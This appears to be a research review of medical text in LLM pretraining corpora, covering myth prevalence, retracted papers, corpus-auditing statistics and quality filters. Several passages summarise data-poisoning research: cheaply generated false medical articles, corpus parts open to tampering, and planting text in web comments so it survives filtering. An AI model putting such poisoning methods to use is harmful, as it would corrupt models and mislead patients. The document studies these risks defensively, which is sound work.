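More than a fifth of the health pages in FineWeb-2 promote a product or service or deal with supplements and alternative medicine, while only 3.3% are clinical guidelines. In the PDFs, guidelines outnumber those two categories combined. The categories don't measure accuracy, since a promotional page may just be a clinic's price list and a government policy document can be out of date. The shares are approximate because the classifier's F1 score was only 0.75 when Huang and colleagues compared its labels with a larger model's. They may also differ for English pages.

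### Journals or the open web?

Adding scholarly collections can shift a corpus's medical text from mostly web pages to mostly research. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) took 14.4% of their corpus, The Pile, from PubMed Central, a US government archive of full biomedical articles, 3.1% from PubMed abstracts and 0.3% from summaries of medical research grants. These shares count each document twice, because Gao and colleagues repeated the three collections to give them more weight. Common Crawl makes up 18.1% of The Pile. If 6.5% of that portion concerns health, The Pile contains about fifteen times as much biomedical research as health text from Common Crawl.

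*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) reports that Dolma contains about 3,060 billion tokens, including 2,479 billion from Common Crawl, 89 billion from Reddit and 70 billion from academic papers on all subjects. If 6.5% of the Common Crawl text is about health, that would be about 160 billion tokens, more than twice the size of the whole academic portion. A model trained on Dolma therefore learns medicine from a very different mixture of text than one trained on The Pile.

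Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, looked at how much of The Pile's medical content comes from moderated sources. Before running a poisoning experiment, they sorted its 22 parts into "stable" and "vulnerable" ones. A part is vulnerable if people could add text to it without peer review, expert checks or similar control. Seven parts met that description:

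- Common Crawl
- OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to
- GitHub
- Stack Exchange
- Hacker News
- film and television subtitles
- YouTube subtitles

These seven make up about 44% of The Pile, based on Gao and colleagues' figures. Their share of the medical content is smaller, because PubMed supplies most of the medical terms that Alber and colleagues searched for. Amplyfi's *Data poisoning*, a company blog post about Alber and colleagues' study, puts the vulnerable share of medical concepts at 27.4%. That figure is second-hand, but it fits the study's supplement, which describes Common Crawl's contribution as smaller than PubMed's but still significant.

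Even if the 27.4% is exact, it measures how much of the medical content comes from places where anyone could have planted a falsehood, not how much of it is wrong. Project Gutenberg counts as stable because nobody can tamper with a book published before 1919, although Alber and colleagues acknowledge that its medicine may be outdated. Wikipedia counts as stable because volunteers moderate it. Under this classification, a Victorian manual recommending mercury would count as stable, and a hospital's current advice on stroke would count as vulnerable if it came from Common Crawl.

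### Counting documents that endorse a false claim

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, looked for errors more directly. They chose 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, turned each into a pair of keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and searched Dolma, C4 and RedPajama for documents containing both keywords.

Many of these documents mention the two words in unrelated places. Jia and colleagues therefore scanned them for ones in which the keywords appeared within 200 characters of each other, and kept up to 100 for each pair. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each of these as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. The support ratio is the share of documents taking a side that endorse the claim:

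support ratio = supporting / (supporting + opposing)

To estimate how many endorsing documents the whole corpus contains, Jia and colleagues scaled up from the sample:

endorsing documents = supporting / (supporting + opposing + unclear) × close share × all documents with both keywords

The close share is the proportion of scanned documents in which the keywords were close together. Suppose 400,000 documents contain both keywords, and the researchers scan 200 of them and find 100 close matches, so the close share is 0.5. GPT-4o labels 25 of the 100 as supporting, 55 as opposing and 20 as unclear. The support ratio excludes the unclear documents, so it is 25/80, or 31%. The estimated number of endorsing documents uses the supporting share of all 100 matches, including the unclear ones, so it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 400,000, or 50,000.

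The table gives the results. Chelation uses drugs that bind to metals in the body, Gerson therapy is a diet with juices and coffee enemas, and MMS, or "Miracle Mineral Solution", is a bleach sold as a cure.

| Claim | Support ratio, Dolma | Endorsing documents, Dolma | Support ratio, C4 | Support ratio, RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 330 | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoride in water raises cancer risk | 61% | 5,000 | 75% | 56% |
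| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 50% | 57% |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 54% | 47% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 44% | 25% |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 30% | 27,000 | – | 35% |
| Masks reduce oxygen levels | 29% | 390 | 0% | 33% |
| Chelation treats autism | 23% | 990 | 44% | 24% |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 | 19% | 0% |
| 5G causes COVID-19 | 13% | 7,000 | – | 4% |
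| MMS treats autism | 6% | 120 | 58% | 5% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 4% | 10% |

Medical claims rank very differently by the number of documents that endorse them than by the share of documents taking a side that do. Dolma contains about 140 times as many documents endorsing the vaccine–autism claim as documents endorsing magnet therapy for arthritis. But the vaccine claim has been debunked so often that opposing documents outnumber supporting ones by more than two to one. Few people have written against magnet therapy, so two-thirds of the documents that take a side endorse it.

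Some of the C4 figures are based on very little text. The 58% for MMS and autism corresponds to an estimated 8 endorsing documents. Two of the C4 cells are empty because the corpus predates the pandemic, and most of the documents that mention masks and oxygenation are about things like spa treatments.

Jia and colleagues also tried the method on a well-established fact, that the MMR vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles. In Dolma, 17% of the documents that took a side opposed it, mostly with personal anecdotes. That is a larger share than supported the microchip claim.

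### Who writes the endorsing documents?

Jia and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the endorsing documents in Dolma into nine types of source, using each document's web address and first 5,000 characters. Most came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few from peer-reviewed research, clinicians' forums or medical encyclopaedias.

The result suggests that a builder could remove many endorsing documents by dropping commercial sites and blogs, but it doesn't show how many accurate documents from the same kinds of site would also be lost. In the French data, commercial pages alone make up 14.5% of the health pages, and most probably don't mention vaccines and autism. News articles are a particular problem for this approach, since newspapers also publish many of the debunkings.

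Jia and colleagues sorted documents that explain abbreviations used in hospital notes by source. Research publications were the largest source, supplying a median of 46% of the documents for the abbreviations in one test set and 33% in another. Patient forums supplied only 1–2% of the documents for a typical abbreviation, but 56% of those that use "BM" to mean breast milk. Removing forums from a corpus because they contain dubious advice would therefore remove much of the text from which a model can learn that usage.

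Open corpora contain a lot of writing about medicine for patients and researchers, but little of what doctors write to each other at work. The abbreviation "AVSS" ("afebrile, vital signs stable"), for example, appears 10,766 times in a collection of hospital discharge notes, but Jia and colleagues estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma explain it. Across 100 such terms, frequency in the hospital notes was only weakly correlated with frequency in Dolma (0.15).

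### Do models repeat the claims?

Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models about each claim in two ways. They asked directly, as in "Is there any evidence that chelation therapy treats cancer?", and with a question that presupposed the claim, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" One of the researchers then judged whether each answer denied the claim, supported it or was neutral.

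| Answers from the four general models | Denied the claim | Neutral | Supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 85% | 4% | 10% |
| Question that presupposed the claim | 54% | 13% | 31% |

Each row covers about 48 answers (12 claims and four models), so the increase from 10% to 31% is from about 5 supportive answers to about 15. All four models correctly answered that there was no evidence for chelation as a cancer treatment. But when the question took the treatment for granted, Flan-T5 answered that doctors use chelation for cancer, and the answers from Alpaca and Llama 3.1 implied that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence. Models with extra medical training were no safer overall, supporting the claims in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to questions that assumed the claims were true.

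The four models, Alpaca 7B, Flan-T5 11B, OLMo Instruct 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, are small and now old, so the percentages aren't a guide to current chatbots. But the same models were tested on both kinds of question, so their overall weakness can't explain the contrast between the two.

Jia and colleagues also report that models seemed more likely to endorse claims with high support ratios. None of the three models with public corpora denied the claims about fluoride or magnet therapy, which have the two highest ratios in Dolma and C4. (In RedPajama, Gerson therapy has a slightly higher ratio than both.) To test the link, the researchers scored a denial 0, a neutral answer 1 and a supportive answer 2, then added up the scores for each claim. The totals had a correlation of 0.28 with the support ratio and −0.20 with the number of endorsing documents.

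Jia and colleagues call neither correlation strong, but conclude that the ratio is the more reliable indicator. The data don't support even that conclusion, because with only 12 claims, a correlation of this kind would have to reach about 0.59 before chance became an unlikely explanation. When the researchers split the claims into halves with low and high ratios, OLMo's average score rose from 0.33 in the low half to 0.67 in the high half. With six claims in each half, that is a rise from 2 points to 4, which a single supportive answer could produce. Alpaca's rise was larger, from 0.5 to 1.5. A model may plausibly learn the majority view among the documents that discuss a claim. The results are compatible with this, but too few to establish it.

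### How precise is a support ratio?

Even for a single claim, 100 documents give only a rough estimate. If all 100 take a side and 31 endorse the claim, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 100) ≈ 0.09

so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%. Jia and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of documents were unclear, often because they were long lists of terms. If 40 of the 100 were unclear, only 60 would count towards the ratio, and the range would widen to about 19–43%. The difference between 31% in Dolma and 25% in RedPajama is therefore too small to show that RedPajama is cleaner on this subject.

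The estimate of 46,000 documents is even less precise. With 40 unclear documents, about 19 of the 100 would be supportive, with a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points either way. That would give a range of about 27,000 to 65,000 documents, before adding any error in the close share.

These ranges assume that GPT-4o labelled every document correctly. If it mislabelled one in ten documents on each side, a true ratio of 26% would appear as 31%, and a claim with no support would appear to have 10%. The low ratios for microchips and 5G could come largely from such errors.

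The keyword search also misses relevant documents. A blogger who writes that "the jab" gave a child "ASD" uses neither "vaccines" nor "autism". An article may also name the vaccine in its first paragraph and the supposed harm in its fifth. The counts are therefore probably too low. The ratio could be too high or too low, depending on whether supporters or opponents of a claim use the formal terms more often.

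### Why twelve claims can't give an error rate

Jia and colleagues chose the claims because people dispute them, and a support ratio leaves out the many health documents that never mention those claims. An auditor therefore can't apply the results to medical text in general, and the same limit applies to the prevalence figures for vaccine posts.

Across the 12 claims, RedPajama contains an estimated 34,500 endorsing documents. That number equals about 0.3% of the 11.5 million documents in TheBlueScrubs, and the real share is probably lower because RedPajama contains duplicates that SlimPajama doesn't. RedPajama's 12 support ratios average 29%, but this average doesn't measure how much of its medical text is wrong.

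The 0.3% counts only these 12 false statements, so it isn't an error rate either. It would miss a wrong dose for a child, an outdated rule about aspirin or a claim that cinnamon cures diabetes. A longer list of famous myths would raise the total but would still miss ordinary mistakes that nobody has thought to search for.

### Retracted papers

A corpus may contain a retracted paper without its retraction notice. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, the collection of academic papers within Dolma, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. Gracia matched papers by title and year, checked a sample of the matches, and estimated that peS2o contains about 12,200 of the retracted papers, or about one in three.

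The share was higher in health and biology, where about 8,800 of 18,553 retracted papers (48%) were present. In a sample from all subjects, 79% of the retracted papers had no indication anywhere in the corpus that they had been retracted, so a model trained on peS2o would learn from most of them as if they were sound.

Not every retracted paper is false. The notices often give several reasons, and Gracia counted how many of the matched papers had each one.

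| Reason in the retraction notice | Share of matched papers |
|---|---|
| Errors or unreliable results | 27% |
| Paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) or manipulated peer review | 22% |
| Duplicated or manipulated images | 17% |
| Plagiarism | 11% |
| Duplicate publication | 10% |
| Falsified or invented data | 7% |

Some of the 8,800 health and biology papers may report correct findings, since a paper can be plagiarised or published twice and still be accurate.

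The 12,200 retracted papers are also a small part of the collection. If each is as long as the average PubMed Central article in The Pile, they total about 110 million tokens, less than 0.2% of the 70 billion tokens of academic text in Dolma. But journals retract only papers whose faults somebody has noticed and pursued, and a bad result can spread through unretracted papers. Gracia found that other researchers were still citing 53% of a random sample of retracted papers at least a year after retraction. Gracia checked 24 of these citations. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

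The study calls for some caution because an AI model did almost all the reading and checking. The first test of the matching method also fell short of the standard Gracia had set in advance, though a larger check then found that 145 of 150 matches were correct. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool used in the study. But both the corpus and the list of retractions are public, so the main result is easy to test, and retracted papers are among the easiest errors to remove. A corpus builder can look up each paper in a database and drop it or attach a warning, without judging its medical claims.

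### Text written by AI

AI-written health text can enter a corpus in two ways. Crawlers collect pages that people have generated with AI and published, and some corpus builders use a language model to rewrite web documents before training.

The date of the crawl matters for the first kind. C4 comes from 2019 and The Pile from 2020 or earlier, before chatbots made it easy to produce articles in bulk. Alber and colleagues paid less than $100 to generate 50,000 false medical articles for their poisoning experiment, which is more than the estimated number of documents in Dolma that endorse a link between vaccines and autism. Crawlers might skip most such spam articles, or spam filters might remove them. But for an obscure remedy such as magnet therapy, with about 330 endorsing documents in Dolma, a few hundred that got through would be enough to change the balance. A support ratio from an old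 crawl may therefore be a poor estimate for a new one.

Rewriting can introduce errors even when it is meant to improve the text. Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite French health documents to use more medical terms, with strict instructions not to invent facts or change the meaning. They then used a second model to compare 501 rewritten documents with the originals and flag problems. They read the documents flagged for invented facts and found that most of the flags were correct.

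Two kinds of error recurred. When the original text was thin or garbled, the model sometimes made up a fluent account of a patient's case. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones, and in one document it reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline. These errors are hard to trace because an auditor who follows the document back to its web address will find a page that doesn't contain them.

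## How could an auditor estimate the share of inaccurate medical text in a corpus?

Counts of disputed claims and retracted papers miss most of the ways a medical document can be wrong. To estimate the overall share of inaccurate documents, an auditor has to draw a random sample of a corpus's medical documents and have experts check them. If about 6% of the documents are inaccurate, roughly 2,000 expert labels will give an estimate to within one percentage point. An automated rater can reduce the number of labels needed, but it can't replace the experts, because it may flag more than twice as many documents as are actually wrong.

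### Drawing the sample

The auditor first has to decide which documents are medical. TheBlueScrubs, with its 11.5 million documents from SlimPajama, is a convenient starting point but incomplete. The classifier that Felipe and colleagues used to find medical text missed about 15% of it on an outside test set, and they then kept only the documents with high scores. An auditor who wants to cover all the medical text should also sample lower-scoring documents.

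The estimated share can depend on whether the auditor counts documents, tokens or claims. In TheBlueScrubs, C4 supplies 57% of the documents but only 23% of the tokens, because its documents are much shorter than those from RedPajama's own Common Crawl portion. If 10% of the C4 documents and 2% of the rest were inaccurate, and the inaccurate documents were of typical length for their source, they would make up about 6.5% of all documents but about 3.9% of all tokens. Counting individual claims would be more informative than either, but experts would have to list every claim on every page. It is more practical to call a document inaccurate if it contains at least one inaccurate claim, and to record its length so that the auditor can also report a share of tokens.

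Experts waste time when they label near-copies separately. Jia and colleagues found that many of the documents they couldn't classify were low-quality pages that largely repeated one another. An auditor can group such copies, have experts label one from each group, and count that label once for each copy that remains in the training data.

The auditor then divides the documents by source and topic, draws a random sample from each group, and weights each group's result by its share of the corpus. This guarantees that small groups, such as pages about supplements, appear in the sample. Picking websites at random and taking several pages from each may take less work, but pages from one site tend to share the same errors, so they give a less precise estimate than the same number of unrelated pages. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares comments by different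 reviewers of the same scientific papers, calculates its margins of error by resampling whole papers, and an auditor could similarly resample whole websites.

### Labelling the documents

Two physicians should read each document independently, without seeing the rater's score or, where possible, the source. *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* describes a similar blind audit. Native Basque speakers assessed 100 random documents from each of three corpora, in mixed order and without knowing which corpus each came from.

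The physicians need a fixed list of guidelines and systematic reviews with a cut-off date. They then give each document one of three labels: it contains an inaccurate claim, it contains none, or it contains no clear error but makes a claim that the evidence hasn't settled. The auditor should report the third group separately. If 5% of documents are inaccurate and 8% are unsettled, counting the unsettled ones as inaccurate would raise the reported rate to 13%.

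### Correcting a rater's count

As in the earlier example of a million documents, an auditor who knows an automated rater's sensitivity (how much of the inaccurate text it flags) and specificity (how much of the sound text it passes) can correct its count. (Here, "sound" means that the experts found no inaccurate claim.) The general formula starts from the two groups of documents that the rater flags:

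flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

flagged share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its two authors published in 1978 for disease screening tests. If a rater with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 14% of documents, the corrected share is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.70, or 5.7%. For a corpus the size of TheBlueScrubs, the numbers would be:

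| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate documents | 526,000 | 131,000 | 657,000 |
| Sound documents | 1,084,000 | 9,759,000 | 10,843,000 |
| Total | 1,610,000 | 9,890,000 | 11,500,000 |

The rater's positive predictive value is 526,000 / 1,610,000, or about a third, so it would still make a poor filter.

The corrected share depends heavily on the specificity. If specificity were 0.86 instead of 0.90, the rater would flag 14% of documents even if none were inaccurate, and the corrected share would be zero. If it were 0.94, the corrected share would be 10.8%. Sensitivity matters much less in this example. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 lowers the corrected share only from 6.7% to 5.0%.

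An auditor who estimates a rater's specificity from 200 sound documents and gets 0.90 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The true share of inaccurate documents could then be anywhere from zero to about 11%, even if the rater has scored all 11.5 million documents.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this problem. In a survey of pregnant women and girls in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, or 5.3%. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to about 10%. The standard error was this large mainly because the estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 people without HIV.

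The auditor must also measure the rater's errors on the same unit as the flagged share. A fact-checker's sensitivity for single claims, for example, can't be used to correct its count of inaccurate documents. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model that checked the work of automated agents, warns against a similar mismatch, in which a share of conversational turns is corrected with a sensitivity measured on types of error. The study also notes that a rater flagging nothing doesn't, on its own, set any limit on the true error rate.

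### Combining expert labels with machine scores

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to combine a few expert labels with many machine scores without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The method measures how far the rater's count is off in the expert-labelled sample, then subtracts that error from its count for the corpus:

estimate = flagged share of corpus − (flagged share of sample − inaccurate share of sample)

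Suppose the rater flags 14% of the corpus as inaccurate. In a random sample of 2,000 documents, it flags 290 (14.5%), while the experts find 118 inaccurate (5.9%). The rater overestimates the inaccurate share of the sample by 8.6 percentage points, so subtracting 8.6 points from 14% gives an estimate of 5.4% for the corpus.

The result is unbiased even if the rater is poor, but a poor rater can make it less precise than the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight, λ, that controls how much the rater's scores count:

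estimate = inaccurate share of sample + λ × (flagged share of corpus − flagged share of sample)

The auditor ignores the rater when λ is 0 and uses the original formula when λ is 1. In this example, the best value is about 0.31, which gives an estimate of 5.9 + 0.31 × (14 − 14.5), or 5.7%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the precision of these methods. The first four rows of the table apply these formulas to the example, with a true share of 5.7% and a rater that scores the whole corpus. The last row uses a standard formula from survey sampling.

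| Method | Margin of error with 2,000 expert labels | Labels needed for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±1.0 point | 2,070 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.9 points | 7,370 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.4 points | 3,800 |
| PPI++ | ±0.9 points | 1,620 |
| Experts read a larger share of the flagged documents | ±0.7 points | 1,040 |

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the auditor would need more than three times as many expert labels as with no rater. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the correction is better than using human labels alone. To meet their condition, the rater in the example would need a specificity of about 97.5%. None of the seven language models they tested as judges of chatbot answers met the condition on their main benchmark, though one did on an easier one.

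PPI++ does better, but saves only about a fifth of the labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the fraction of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the machine's scores and the true labels. That squared correlation is 0.22 here. A rater with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 would raise it to 0.64 and reduce the number of labels needed to about 750.

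The rater in the example is most useful for choosing which documents the experts read. The best plan is for the experts to label about 415 of the documents it flags and 625 of those it passes. If they find errors in 33% of the first group and 1.3% of the second, weighting these rates by each group's share of the documents gives an estimate of 0.14 × 33% + 0.86 × 1.3%, or 5.7%. The 1.3% represents only about eight documents, so the margin of error is itself approximate.

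Pinterest uses a similar approach to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples items with high risk scores more often, then gives those items less weight to compensate. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. But in a simulation, relying too heavily on the scores made the margin of error almost three times as wide as relying on them moderately, because a few low-scoring items then carried too much weight.

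Every method that uses a random labelled sample requires the sample to come from the corpus under audit. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, add that researchers shouldn't use the same labels to train and correct the rater. The rater will look more accurate on documents it has already seen, and the margin of error will be too small.

### How many labels do rare errors need?

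Rearranging the margin-of-error formula used earlier for support ratios gives the size of a random sample:

labels = 1.96² × share × (1 − share) / margin²

Corpus builders who check documents by hand often need only a rough estimate. *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes a manual inspection of 385 documents per dataset, which gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points when the true share is 50%. That is enough to tell a good dataset from a bad one, but if 1% of documents are inaccurate, a sample of 385 will contain only about four inaccurate ones.

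When inaccurate text is rare, the estimate needs a smaller margin of error. The table shows how many labels an auditor needs, without a rater, for a margin equal to a fifth of the true share.

| True share | Margin | Expert-labelled documents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±2 points | 860 |
| 5% | ±1 point | 1,830 |
| 1% | ±0.2 points | 9,510 |
| 0.1% | ±0.02 points | 96,000 |

In every row, the sample contains about 90 inaccurate documents. At 20 minutes a document, two physicians would need a combined 1,200 hours or so to label the sample for a 5% share. It is therefore feasible to audit inaccurate claims in general, but usually not to estimate the share of one rare myth separately.

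Machine scores are also least reliable for rare errors. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the rater wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags will be false. They therefore try to reduce false alarms before looking for more violations.

A random sample also does little to locate rare errors. A sample of 2,000 could easily miss a few hundred copies of a wrong children's dose, all from one website. An auditor can complement the sample with a targeted search. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) gave an AI agent tools to search the Slovak part of FineWeb2 for systematic faults. The agent had to show that each fault recurred, write a query that retrieved the affected documents, read some of them, and measure how much of the corpus was affected. A medical auditor could set the same requirements and have a physician confirm that the claims are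 wrong.

### Error rates that differ by topic

A rater that works well on hospital leaflets may do badly on pages about supplements. Suppose supplement pages make up 14% of a corpus, and the rater has a sensitivity of 0.80 on every topic. Suppose also that its specificity is 0.90 for the corpus as a whole but lower for supplement pages.

| | Supplement pages | Other medical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.92 |
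| True inaccurate share | 20% | 3% |
| Flagged share | 36% | 10.2% |
| Corrected with the overall specificity of 0.90 | 37% | 0.2% |

The overall estimate is still correct, at 5.4%, but the estimates for the two topics are badly wrong. The overall estimate would also be wrong if the auditor reused the same error rates for a different corpus. If supplement pages made up 30% of the second corpus, the true share of inaccurate text would be 8.1%, but the corrected estimate would be 11.3%.

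Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction partly because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it remains valid when a new set of documents has a different share of errors. But the correction assumes that the rater's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. Fiedler had language models judge two smaller models' answers to exam questions, and measured each judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, on which the rater in the worked example scores 0.70. The better judge scored 0.64 and 0.67 on the two models' answers in maths, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. There, using one model's error rates for both led to the confident conclusion that the wrong model was more accurate.

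An auditor should have experts label a fresh sample from every corpus. Comparing topics requires a separate labelled sample for each one, so estimating ten topics at the same precision would take about ten times as many labels as a single overall estimate.

### When the experts disagree

These margins of error are calculated as if the expert labels were correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, specifying that either people agree or a rule set in advance resolves their disagreements. If physicians wrongly label 2% of sound documents as inaccurate, they will add nearly 2 percentage points to the estimate, and labelling more documents won't remove the error.

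Disagreement between reviewers can easily affect the estimate more than sample size does. Suppose one physician marks 100 of 2,000 documents as inaccurate and another marks 140, but they agree on only 70. The share is 3.5% if both must agree and 8.5% if either is enough, and that range is much wider than the one-point margin from sampling. A third physician can settle the 100 disputed documents, but the auditor should still publish the original range. Careful procedures don't remove the problem entirely. Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three human reviewers still differed measurably from a single review.

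Physicians who disagree about a fact can look it up in the reference list. If they disagree because of conflicting guidelines or ambiguous wording, they should use the "unsettled" label, since a forced majority vote would make the result look more certain than it is.

### What the report should disclose

Pinterest's system stores the sampled items, their weights, the model's answers and the versions of the model, prompt and policy, so that staff can check any published figure. An audit of a corpus needs a similar record, and its report should include:

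- the version of the corpus, the rule for selecting medical documents, and the treatment of duplicates
- the unit, the sampling plan and each document's chance of selection
- the reference list, its cut-off date and the instructions to the experts
- the experts' qualifications, their raw agreement and kappa, and how they settled disputes
- the inaccurate and unsettled shares, with margins of error, for the whole corpus and for any topic with enough labels
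- the rater's version and prompt, and its sensitivity and specificity by topic, with margins of error
- the sampled documents and their labels, or their identifiers if the auditor can't republish the text

A headline result should include enough detail for readers to interpret it, as in this invented example: "In June 2026, 5.7% of the medical documents in this corpus (margin of error 0.9 points) contained at least one claim that contradicted the listed guidelines, and a further 8% contained only unsettled claims." The same corpus could be described by the statement "14% of the medical text was flagged as inaccurate," but this omits the date, the margin of error and the guidelines, and counts unsettled claims as inaccurate.

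## What do quality filters do to medical text?

The common filters for web text discard most of what they process, including medical pages, without checking whether medical claims are accurate. C4's rules favour whole sentences and exclude banned words, FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours text suited to a school lesson, and the DataComp-LM classifier favours text that resembles a chatbot's answers. Filters made for medicine mostly select text that uses technical vocabulary or resembles exam questions. Some of them improve a model's test scores, but none of their builders reports checking whether the filter removes inaccurate medical text.

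### C4's rules and word list

C4's filters took English text from the April 2019 crawl and dropped every line that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark, and every document with fewer than five sentences. These rules remove menus and buttons, but also some useful medical information, because leaflets often put symptoms and doses in lists. A page about strokes could keep its introduction and lose the list of warning signs.

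The builders also removed every document that contained any word from a public list of obscene words. The list includes "sex", so this would have removed a clinic's advice on safe sex and any trial report that gives its results by age and sex.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of the word list by rebuilding C4 without it. The rebuilt version has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million and 156 billion in C4, so the list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times as many as the rest, presumably because a longer document has more chances to include a listed word. A long article on contraception is therefore more likely to be removed than a short advertisement for pills.

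Dodge and colleagues then sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, which held 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. C4 therefore lost some health content, but the study gives no separate figure for it.

The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In a small sample of the removed documents that mentioned the word "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual. The list probably removed some health advice for gay men and some Black patients' accounts of their illnesses.

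Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists in this way. Later builders have loosened some of C4's other rules. For example, FineWeb's builders left out the rule about punctuation at the end of a line, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

### School lessons and chatbot answers

Penedo and colleagues also made FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb. They had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, trained a small classifier to imitate the scores, and kept the pages the classifier scored 3 or higher. This removed about 92% of the original dataset and left 1.3 trillion tokens (*EngGPT2*, 2026). Models trained on the remaining pages did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

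*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reproduces the scoring instructions, with small changes for other languages. The score measures how useful a page would be for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". To earn its third point, a page should be suitable for educational use and introduce key concepts from school curricula. An explanation of how the heart pumps blood fits that description, but even an accurate guideline on treating sepsis doesn't. Truth isn't one of the criteria, although they may still help exclude some false claims indirectly, since a sales page for supplements makes a poor lesson.

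The classifier also responds to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages (7% according to the abstract) went from failing the threshold to passing it. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas tested. The cinnamon page would probably also score higher if it were rewritten in encyclopaedic prose, even if it still promised a cure.

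Some of the problem comes from the scores used to train the classifier. When students rated 100 pages using the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a newer Llama model's. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

*DataComp-LM* uses a simpler classifier, which looks only at single words and pairs of words. Its positive examples are AI-written answers to instructions from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and top-voted answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Its negative examples are random web pages. *DataComp-LM* keeps the 10% of documents that most resemble the positive examples. Readers tend to vote for clear, satisfying answers, which can still be wrong about medical topics such as vitamins.

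*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that these examples are mostly instructions, questions and answers rather than encyclopaedia articles or books. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier trained on the same kinds of example. The classifier's top-ranked document was about a fashion label that had set aside $10,000 for medical workers' supplies, while many documents it scored zero were well written and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat text that wasn't in question-and-answer form, such as news articles, as low quality. A page headed "Does cinnamon lower blood sugar?" could therefore outrank a trial report on the same question, regardless of which was correct.

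### What happens to text that someone plants?

Filters might still stop deliberate falsehoods, if these tend to look like spam. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined this with HalfLife, their method for estimating how likely text posted on other people's web pages is to end up in a training corpus. They replaced readers' comments in crawled pages with their own text, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the pages through text extraction and filters based on those for Dolma 3.

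The filters dropped most of the pages, but even the small share that survived would be many documents in a crawl of billions of pages. The planted text survived nearly as often as the comments it had replaced, as one would expect if the filters select pages by length, language and style, regardless of what the comments claim.

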